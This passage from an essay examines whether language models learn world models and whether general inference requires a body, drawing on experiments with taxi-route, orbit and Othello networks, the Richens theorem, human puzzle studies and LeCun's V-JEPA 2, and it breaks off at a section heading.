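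Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even for the model trained on random wandering, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To test whether the model had the right map but made occasional slips, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random slips do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

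This is a stronger demonstration than Marcus's chess anecdotes, but it concerns small networks built for one task. Brodsky's article, published by IBM, opens with the claim that large language models give good directions in New York and fail at simple detours. The researchers did not test any general language models on the streets, but they did test some on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. However, its compression score was only 0.21, so it usually failed to treat two sets of clues with the same meaning as equivalent. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is not a reasoning model.

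Part of the failure on the streets came from the network's shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test with an 88-million-parameter transformer, about the size of Vafa's smaller one, but with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones. Adding layers improved the results substantially, while widening them made almost no difference. This makes sense because keeping track of a position takes many small updates in sequence, and each layer can make another one. The paper also removed test cases that required longer planning than the training routes had, since a model with a good map could fail those for other reasons. The improvement therefore doesn't directly measure how much depth helped on the original test.

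### From planetary orbits to gravity

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits of planets, but he did not know why the planets moved that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the orbits and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should find this easy, because the force between a planet and its sun depends only on their masses and the distance between them:

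F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsense, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison favours the simple method. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets alike, so the network had almost no way to work out a planet's mass from its path, while the simple method was told the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. In their test on our solar system, they scaled the forces within each orbit so that mass did not matter, and the network still did badly. The conclusion therefore still holds, although the five strange formulas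 make it look stronger than it is.

The researchers also tried three general reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told what the values were, and had to fill in the rest. For a single planet, multiplying the force by the square of the distance gives the same number at every point, so the pattern is easy to find for anyone who thinks of gravity. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. Similarly, Claude could name the right algorithm for Sotala's sliding puzzle but did not use it. The test covered only five solar systems, and nobody has published a repeat with models from late 2026.

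The same study returned to Othello. After further training to draw the board, one network often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned only as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves. Learning to predict moves still helped with judging which colour had more discs. A transformer trained on moves first was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

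### The theorem that general agents contain world models

None of these experiments shows whether a world model is necessary. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that it is in one setting, where an agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. An action may have several possible results, each with a probability that never changes.

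The agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or doing one of two things. A goal's depth, n, is the number of such steps the agent must achieve in order. On each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its allowed rate of failure.

The theorem says that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the rules of its environment. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular other state. Then the estimate is wrong by at most

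√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent will push it 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to the door opening at most r times, and the right button to the door opening more than r times. A capable agent presses the right button when r is 50 and the left one when r is 90, switching at about 70. The switching point therefore shows roughly how often the door opens, without anyone asking the agent. Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole set of rules.

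With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula puts the estimate for the door within about 7 percentage points of the true probability, and with n = 10,000 within 0.7. When every action has only one possible result, as in the Tower of Hanoi, P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero. An agent that pursues only immediate results is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the environment can be recovered from such an agent's choices, so the agent does not need a world model.

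They also tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the rules with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, and reduced the number of goals the agent must handle.

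The theorem supports half of the critique's fourth premise. If general competence requires a world model, critics are right that a system without one will fall short. But the theorem does not show that language models lack a world model, and it creates a problem for critics because any system that proves general enough must have one, however it acquired it.

The theorem is about behaviour. Richens and colleagues say it shows that the agent's choices encode the rules, not that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, but Marcus would not recognise anything in it as a model. He accepts that the paper partly converges with his argument, but suspects that a function for predicting the next state will not be enough for AGI. He wants representations of particular objects and their properties.

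Nobody has shown that a current language model meets the theorem's conditions either. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is similar to meeting them, but each game sets a single goal, and the theorem requires an agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment.

### Language models as simulators

A more direct test is to have a language model simulate an environment by predicting what happens after a given action in a given situation. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Princeton and other institutions did this in *From Word to World* (2025), using five text-based environments. In one, an agent does household jobs such as cooling a cup and putting it in a coffee machine. The others were a science laboratory, adventure games, a shopping site and software tools.

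According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the household's next state correctly 77% of the time after seeing three examples. That is impressive for a model with no special training, but the model would make a poor simulator. If any error spoiled the run, it would get through ten steps correctly only about 7% of the time.

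Further training on records of real interactions changed this for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both then exceeded 99% in the household and reached about 98.6% in the laboratory, but only about 70% in the adventure games. In the more structured environments, plans that an agent made inside the simulation worked in the real environment more than 90% as often as plans it made there directly. On the shopping site the figure was about 70%, and it rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real observations.

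Within the household and laboratory, these models meet the definition of a world model given at the start of this section. They keep track of a state, apply a rule for how actions change it, and produce predictions that an agent can plan with. Unlike the taxi and orbit networks, they were first trained on ordinary text. But the household is a computer program with fixed rules, and the models learned to reproduce its output. Many more things could happen in a real kitchen that the models would not predict.

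### Which version of the premise survives

Language models have no explicit world model built in, and more training will not add one, because training only adjusts the network's weights. But a model can write an explicit world model when a task requires it, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as Python programs. That partly vindicates Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI, but it also weakens his conclusion, because the language model wrote the programs itself.

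Training a network on prediction can produce a world model. Othello networks built one from lists of moves, and the simulator models learned to track a household from text. But the experiments suggest that the quality of a world model depends on the training task, because a network tends to learn only as much of the world as that task rewards. This may be enough for a perfect score, but the network can still fail when somebody closes a street or asks about forces.

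More data and compute can improve these models, but the taxi results show that the amount is not the most important factor. Going from 2.9 million shortest routes to 31 million varied ones, with a network 17 times as large, made the compression score slightly worse and the model more fragile. Training on random wandering raised the score to 0.50 and let the model handle most detours. That model also had three times as much data as the previous one, but it more likely improved because wandering covers places and situations that shortest routes never do. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games recognised when two openings led to the same board, and it played nearly perfect legal games when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. A network trained on championship games failed at both.

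The simulators needed scale as well as variety. Accuracy in the household and laboratory environments stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded attempts, while accuracy on the shopping site kept improving up to 70,000. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough for the structured environments, but the complex ones needed a larger model.

These patterns suggest that scaling on text should work well for stories, arguments and computer programs, because the web contains an enormous variety of them for a bigger model to learn from. It should work less well for predicting what happens when somebody pushes, drops or pours something. The web contains far fewer detailed records of such events, and more text of the usual kind may add as little about them as more shortest routes added to the map of Manhattan.

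## The claim that general inference comes from having a body

Some critics think that a shortage of text about pushing, dropping and pouring is only part of the problem. They hold that people learn to reason about anything, puzzles and mathematics included, by doing such things. This is the critique's fifth premise, and it has four steps:

1. People can draw sound inferences about almost any subject.
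2. They can do so because they learned about the world by sensing it and acting in it.
3. Text carries only the residue of that learning.
4. A system trained on text therefore lacks general inference, however large it is.

The conclusion also assumes that having a body is the only route to general inference. Without that assumption, someone could accept that people learn to reason through their bodies and that text leaves out most of this experience, and still think a machine can learn to reason from what text does contain. The argument's defenders have been offering reasons for the assumption for fifty years.

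### Know-how, symbols and an octopus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers were then trying to write intelligence down as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that most human competence is know-how, which people gain by practice and cannot turn into rules. People recognise a chair because they know how to sit, and sitting depends on having a body that tires and legs that bend the right way. A list of features could not replace this know-how, because a beanbag and a dentist's chair share hardly any features.

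Half of this objection does not apply to neural networks, which follow no written rules and get their abilities from practice on a great many examples. That is much closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than the programs he attacked were. The remaining half is his claim that the practice has to be bodily.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese, so the learner never finds out what any word means. Harnad proposed that a system must connect a basic set of words to things it can sense, and can then learn the rest through language. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise one at first sight.

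In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move about and stay alive, and very little time to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that reasoning is fairly easy once a creature can sense and act. His robots had no central map of their surroundings and reacted to the world directly. His view conflicts with the critique's fourth premise, since he thought that robots do better without the internal model other critics demand. Language models have also reversed the order he described, because they could write essays and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

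George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez applied the idea to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They trace arithmetic to gathering objects into piles, building things from parts, measuring with a stick and walking along a path. Negative numbers, for example, make sense as steps taken on the other side of the path's starting point. This may be a good account of how people first arrived at these ideas, but it does not follow that every later user has to arrive at them the same way.

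The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and then cuts in and answers in place of one of them. It can handle small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is coming and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

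Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words refer to. A helpful reply about bears wouldn't refute that. But their story is persuasive because the octopus fails at a practical inference that present-day chatbots can make. Chatbots have read a great deal about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from.

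### Newer versions

Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) applies the argument to scaling. Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, doubts that companies can reach AGI by combining models of text, images and actions. He argues that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and that symbols cannot fully represent these tasks. Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be played with pen and paper, so he thinks a network's ability to rebuild an Othello board from a list of moves is a poor guide to what it can learn from descriptions of floors.

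Spiegel also explains how a system might seem to understand the world without doing so. The sentence "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but anyone who has seen both knows that it is absurd. A system that has seen neither could learn a special rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of things and give the right answers without understanding size.

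A system with 10,000 nouns would need up to 100 million such rules for the phrase "is in" alone, but only 10,000 entries if it instead stored a rough size for each thing. Only the system that stored sizes could handle an invented object whose size it had just read. The two systems differ in the same way as memorising sums and carrying digits, and a researcher can test which method a system uses without settling what understanding is.

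Spiegel's best point is that a model may learn the concepts people have without learning how to form new ones. People formed their concepts over hundreds of thousands of years, and only the finished ones reached the training text. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against this point, though the designers built those games from ideas that people already share.

Akila Kadambi of the University of Southern California led a group of neuroscientists and an AI researcher who emphasize what happens inside the body. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes external embodiment, which is interacting with one's surroundings, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring one's own state and keeping it within limits, as bodies do with temperature and blood sugar. *Neuron* published the argument in April 2026.

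The main example from Kadambi and colleagues is the point-light display, a few moving dots that mark a person's joints. People see a human figure at once. One AI model called a slightly rotated still image of such a display a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed even when the researchers exaggerated the positions of the limbs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although small rotations could still cause errors, and models did far worse than people on moving displays. The researchers expect more training and better designs to fix such problems, which is a large concession to the argument for scaling.

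Proponents of this claim think a model would still lack something, because it can interpret the word "hunger" without ever having needed anything. When a guest asks "Where is the salt?", the listener locates their own body, plans a hand movement and guesses that the guest wants the salt. But only the guess is an inference about the guest, and a system without hands can make it.

Kadambi's proposals don't require a biological body either. *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, a news article from her university (McNulty, 2026), reports that the team wants AI to have some working equivalent of internal states, so that a reckless answer has consequences for the system and it holds back when uncertain. The team does not want engineers to copy human biology. Software could provide these states, and Kadambi and colleagues suggest simulated tasks in which a model has to regulate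 its own state.

Other writers define "body" even more broadly. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* that simply scaling up models trained on fixed data will not produce AGI, and that AI must learn by acting. But they count anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its surroundings as embodied, such as a router that adapts to the traffic on a telephone network. Ma and Narayanan count only physical presence, so they would say the router has no body. The two papers disagree about whether intelligence needs embodiment, but they agree on much of what an intelligent system must do.

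### Einstein's elevator

The most specific version of the argument concerns scientific discovery. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that language models can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies that they can invent an explanation for which language has no template.

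His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory predicted almost everything correctly. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of an object, the floor rises to meet it, so the object appears to fall. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same thing.

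Zahavy calls this embodied simulation. Einstein could compare an imagined sensation with a remembered one, which a language model can't do because it has no sensations. Einstein's own account supports Zahavy's view. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular.

But the match between the two situations is also visible on paper. In the elevator, no force acts on a released object while the floor accelerates towards it at a rate a, so every object appears to fall at the rate a. Under gravity, an object falls at the rate

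acceleration = (m_g / m_i) × g

where m_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, m_i is the mass that resists a push, and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are always equal, every object falls at the rate g, and an elevator with a = g reproduces this exactly. Physicists since Newton had known that the masses were equal, and by Einstein's time they had checked it to about one part in a billion. What Einstein added was the conviction that this was no coincidence and that a theory of gravity should start from it. That was an extraordinary judgement, but it is hard to see what a body contributes to it. Everybody who had ever fallen off something had the sensation, and only Einstein drew the conclusion.

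Zahavy proposes giving an AI a simulated world rather than a body, so that it can intervene in that world, for example by cutting the elevator's cable. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the simulation would take place in a landscape of formal systems. If so, a text-trained model should be able to make the leap in mathematics, and the new construction in the Unique Games proof suggests that one has done so.

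Zahavy also thinks that a current model could have done the rest of Einstein's work. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because of a mistaken assumption, which delayed Einstein by two years. Zahavy expects an AI to find such errors by systematically testing which assumptions to give up.

### How general human inference is

The step that people infer generally usually passes without argument. Marcus gives no figures for the people who, he concedes, fail the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, but psychologists have measured how people do on smaller puzzles. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, tested American students who did not know the puzzle and gave them 15 minutes for each size. Some moved the disks on a screen. Others had only a picture of the starting position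 and had to keep track in their heads while they told an experimenter their moves. The results for the 129 students in the analysis were:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Finished on a screen | Finished in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 100% | 91% |
| 5 | 31 | 93% | 63% |

The experimenter told students when they broke a rule and let them look at the board if they lost track. In Apple's tests, a single illegal move counted as failure, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five disks. The comparison does favor Claude in one respect, since it had read the solution many times, whereas the students had never seen it. Still, anyone who takes the collapse at eight disks as proof that a system cannot reason has to explain why more than a third of the students in the harder condition failed at five.

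Marcus answers that people fail because they don't have enough memory, while a language model has gigabytes of it. But storing information isn't the same as keeping track of it, and no amount of storage prevents the stray attention that Raju and Netrapalli blame for models' errors.

People do get better with practice. *Can Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud Promote Performance at the Tower of Hanoi* (Blech, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants practised five-disk problems and were virtually flawless after two days. They learned to follow the method by training on it, which is what critics say of language models.

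The effect of changing the story is more damaging. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon showed in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985) that puzzles with the same structure can differ greatly in difficulty. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) summarises the results. In one version, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes and pass them around under rules that match those of the Tower of Hanoi. In another, the monsters change the sizes of the globes instead of passing them. Every version had the same possible positions and shortest solution as a three-disk Tower of Hanoi, but the hardest took people 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary version with disks and pegs.

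Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difficulty to the limits of working memory, which holds only a few things at once. Anyone can see which disk on a peg is larger, but in the hardest monster puzzles the player has to imagine a globe at its new size and compare it with one that another monster is holding. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal, and could not plan even two moves ahead. Once they had learned the rules well enough to stop thinking about them, they solved the puzzle in about a minute. A program with no body that can hold only about five items reproduced much of this behaviour, including which versions were harder.

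People are also poor at a short logic test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Usually about one person in ten gets it right.

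In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the story so that the cards stood for drinkers and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three-quarters of their students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although none of them had solved the version with letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that language models also reason better when the content is realistic.

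A defender of embodiment can welcome this result, because if people learned to reason by dealing with real situations, they should reason best in them. But then the body supplies competence in familiar cases rather than general inference, and Marcus and Kambhampati say language models have that kind of competence. People reason more generally when they have practice, notation, schooling and colleagues who catch their mistakes, and much of that reaches them through language.

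### What hands add

The body does help with the Tower of Hanoi, partly because people who move real objects have less to remember. In the experiment by Fansher and colleagues, a screen helped students finish. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved the hard version with size-changing globes in half the time when they could move the pieces directly instead of using paper and pencil. A program that records the position of every disk gives a language model similar help, as the software in MAKER did.

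Although the display helped students complete the puzzle, working without it encouraged them to plan. Students who solved the five-disk puzzle in their heads took longer over each move but needed fewer moves, presumably because trial and error works poorly when they cannot see the result. They also reported relying more often on sub-goals and remembered sequences.

Gestures seem to work partly as another memory aid. In *Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving*, 38 people planned their Hanoi moves mentally and were free to move their hands. Eleven gestured with three disks and 18 with four. According to the paper's full title, gesturing on the more complex problem helped people who were less able to hold images in mind.

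A 2010 experiment by Sian Beilock and Susan Goldin-Meadow, *Gesture Changes Thought by Grounding It in Action*, tested problem solving rather than memory. Adults solved the puzzle with real disks, the smallest of which was also the lightest and could be lifted with one hand. They then explained their solution, and most gestured while explaining. Before the adults solved the puzzle again, the researchers secretly changed the weights for half of them, so that the smallest disk was now the heaviest and needed two hands. This group did worse than those who kept the original disks, and the more often its members had used one-handed gestures for the smallest disk, the worse they did. The switch made no difference to other participants, who had not explained their solution.

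The gestures had apparently added information about weight and grip to the way people thought about the puzzle, which is good evidence that bodily action influences human reasoning. But that information was irrelevant to which disk should go where, and it caused trouble as soon as it was out of date.

The review *Grounded and embodied mathematical cognition* finds that children and adults who gesture learn mathematics better, and that making people perform particular movements can influence their reasoning. *Unlocking the Power of Gesture* adds that some children benefit more than others. The advantage is moderate and uneven, and one would expect a larger and more consistent one if inference depended on bodily action.

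### Thinking without sight or movement

People who lack some of the usual bodily experience offer a more direct test of whether it is necessary. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight at about the age of one, became the Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711, the chair Newton had held. In a more systematic study in 2019, Marina Bedny of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues asked people blind from birth and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were, such as "peek" and "stare" or "glow" and "sparkle". The two groups' judgements were nearly the same.

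In 2021 the laboratory compared what blind and sighted people know about colour. Blind people were less likely to know the usual colour of particular things, but they reasoned about colour as sighted people did. They expected two stop signs to be the same colour but not two cars, and they reasoned the same way about invented objects. They must have learned most of this from what other people say. So for at least one sense, people can learn from language to make inferences without the experience, though they miss some of the facts.

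Movement is harder to study, but some children can barely move from infancy. In severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, children never learn to walk or even to sit unaided. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with the disease. Their average IQ was about 110, slightly higher than that of their healthy siblings and of unrelated healthy children. Some had mild forms and had walked, so the study doesn't show how a complete lack of movement would affect reasoning. But the results make it unlikely that ordinary reasoning requires a normal amount of crawling, grasping and throwing.

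Kadambi and colleagues suggest that people understand one another's actions by mapping them onto their own movements. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested a form of this idea in 2016 with a few people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. They had never made ordinary hand movements, yet they recognised and interpreted those of other people as well as anyone else did.

All these people still had other senses, and somebody looked after them and talked to them. No human being has grown up with language alone, so the philosopher David Chalmers approaches the question by argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never sensed anything. Such a being could think about mathematics, logic and its own existence. If the idea is coherent, thought as such does not require senses.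 Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models cannot think, although it may limit what they can think about.

The weak point is that imagining such a thinker doesn't guarantee that one could develop. Harnad could ask where its first meanings would come from. Mathematics is the best case for Chalmers because the rules for using a mathematical symbol capture nearly all of its meaning, which is much less true of a word like "lemon".

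### What text leaves out

Researchers can measure how much of a word's meaning text conveys by comparing a model's ratings of words with people's. Qihui Xu, Ping Li and colleagues did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), using two existing sets of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of the body's own state, and through action with five parts of the body, from the mouth to the feet. The models answered the same questions.

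The models' ratings were most like people's on the qualities that depend least on sense and movement, less like them on sensory qualities, and least like them on qualities involving movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the ratings connected with vision. Step 3 of the argument predicts this pattern. A word like "flower" brings to mind a smell, a texture and a way of holding a stem, and text records these only incompletely.

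The result is weaker evidence about images than it seems, because the models with and without image training also differed in size, age and training methods. An earlier study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues points the other way. Language models judged how similar pairs of colours, sounds or tastes were, and their judgements correlated with people's in all six kinds of sensation tested. The models also reconstructed the colour wheel from names and numbers alone. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, had no special advantage on vision.

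Neither study tested inference. A model that misjudges how strongly people associate a word with using their feet has a slightly wrong picture of human experience, but it can still work out that if every lemon in a crate is unripe and this lemon came from the crate, this lemon is unripe. The missing information would matter for a question that depends on it, such as whether someone could climb a particular wall in wet boots. Text therefore omits some premises that bodily experience would supply, but the concept ratings are no evidence that a model trained on text can't draw conclusions.

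### Necessary, one route, or needed only for skill

Writers on embodiment tend to shift between three claims: that general inference requires a body, that a body is one way to acquire it, and that only physical skill requires a body. The critique of scaling depends on the first and strongest claim, because only that one would mean that scaling on text cannot work.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild, in *Language and Thought* (2024), offers the most direct argument against the claim that general inference comes from having a body. He calls reasoning general when it combines information from different fields, such as place, number and other people's intentions, in a single inference. He observes that the only AI systems that do this well have had extensive training on language, and that as of 2024, networks trained on images or games had not come close. He attributes this to language being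 extremely compressed. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* about 3. A sentence leaves out most details of a situation and keeps the ones people care about, so a system has far fewer possibilities to consider when it works out what follows.

If Rothschild is right, the very feature of text that embodiment theorists criticize makes general inference computationally feasible. Part of his evidence may reflect the fact that companies have spent far more on language models than on anything else, though he denies that this is the whole explanation. He also leaves open how far human thought depends on language in the same way.

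Defenders of the strong conclusion can reply that language models get their reasoning from text written by people with bodies. That is true, and without bodies those people might never have written it. But anyone who replies this way accepts that text can pass on the ability to reason to a system without a body. Together with the proofs by text-trained models and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, this leaves little support for the claim that a body is necessary. A defender could still say, as Bender and Koller might, that such systems don't mean or understand anything, but that is different from saying they cannot infer.

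Having a body is plausibly one way to acquire general inference, since every intelligent animal has one. It may also be an efficient way, because a child hears a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. But that is no reason to think that general inference can't also come from text.

The evidence that people cite for the strong view often fits the weakest one. Paolo and colleagues rely on a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. The passive kitten failed to develop normal visual responses, such as stretching out its paws as it came down towards a surface and avoiding a steep drop, but it recovered after about two days of moving freely. The experiment shows that an animal has to move to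 learn how its own movements change what it sees, but it did not test whether the kittens could reason.

Spiegel's examples of the car, the knot and the meal are relevant here too. If AGI must include repairing a car, it needs something that can hold a spanner. That requirement follows from the definition, but it doesn't show what a system must have experienced to reason about cars. Engineers can test how much of the skill itself a machine can learn from video or by practising in a simulation.

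## Systems trained on video and action

Several laboratories are building systems that learn from video or from their own actions, and some of the researchers expect this to produce better reasoning in general as well as better robots. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the world in an abstract form by watching it, while Sutton wants systems that learn from what happens when they act. Other engineers have kept the language model and connected it to a robot.

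### What a child sees by the age of four

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world, and he supports this with a calculation. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compared a language model's training text with what reaches a child's brain through the eyes:

text: 3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 1 byte per second = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

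A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, but a four-year-old has already taken in about 1.3 times as many bytes through the senses.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. Two years earlier, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) assumed 10 bytes per second and less training text for the language model, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. The lower rate is more plausible, because *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch and colleagues, 2006) estimated that one human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. Two eyes would then send 2.5 million bytes per second, close to LeCun's later figure of 2 million.

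Counting bytes also treats all of them as equally useful. At LeCun's rate, a child takes in as many bytes every second and a half as there are in *War and Peace*, but most of them repeat what the eyes sent a moment before. But the count also leaves out hearing, touch, and whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

The calculation is a poor explanation of human reasoning, because children who are blind from birth receive none of these bytes and still learn to reason. Machines also have plenty of video to learn from. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he helped build, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it can't do most of what a four-year-old can. His stronger argument is about how a system should learn from what it sees.

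### Why LeCun doesn't want to predict pixels

A video model could learn the way a language model does, by predicting what comes next, but with pixels instead of tokens. LeCun thinks this fails because video, unlike text, is full of detail that nobody can predict.

Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge rolls left half the time and right half the time. A pixel on either slope is then bright (1) in half the possible futures and dark (0) in the other half. If training penalises squared error, the best guess for each pixel is 0.5, so the model predicts two faint balls, which never happens. LeCun and his colleagues got blurry predictions of this kind in 2016.

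Newer video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future and inventing the details. LeCun still rejects generative models. "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world", he told an audience in Paris in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. A robot crossing a lawn needs to predict where a rolling ball will go but not how each blade of grass will move. He therefore proposes predicting a summary of the scene that leaves out the grass, an approach he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

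### How a joint-embedding model learns and plans

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known version. Its first stage of training uses only video:

1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides some of them.
2. A network, the encoder, turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its encoding.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the hidden blocks. It guesses the encodings of the hidden blocks.
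4. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the real encodings. Training reduces the total difference between these and the guesses.

If the networks gave every block the same encoding, every prediction would be perfect but the encodings would be useless. To prevent this, the second encoder's weights are set to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's instead of being trained directly. LeCun conceded in 2024 that researchers do not completely understand why methods of this kind work.

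In the second stage, Meta froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. This predictor takes the encoding of the current frame, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame, so it is a world model in the sense used earlier. The action is seven numbers that give the change in the hand's position, angle and grip.

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result, which the software encodes. The software draws 800 random actions, predicts the outcome of each, keeps those whose outcomes are closest to the goal, and draws 800 more similar to them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and starts again. Choosing each action takes about 16 seconds.

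### What V-JEPA 2 could do

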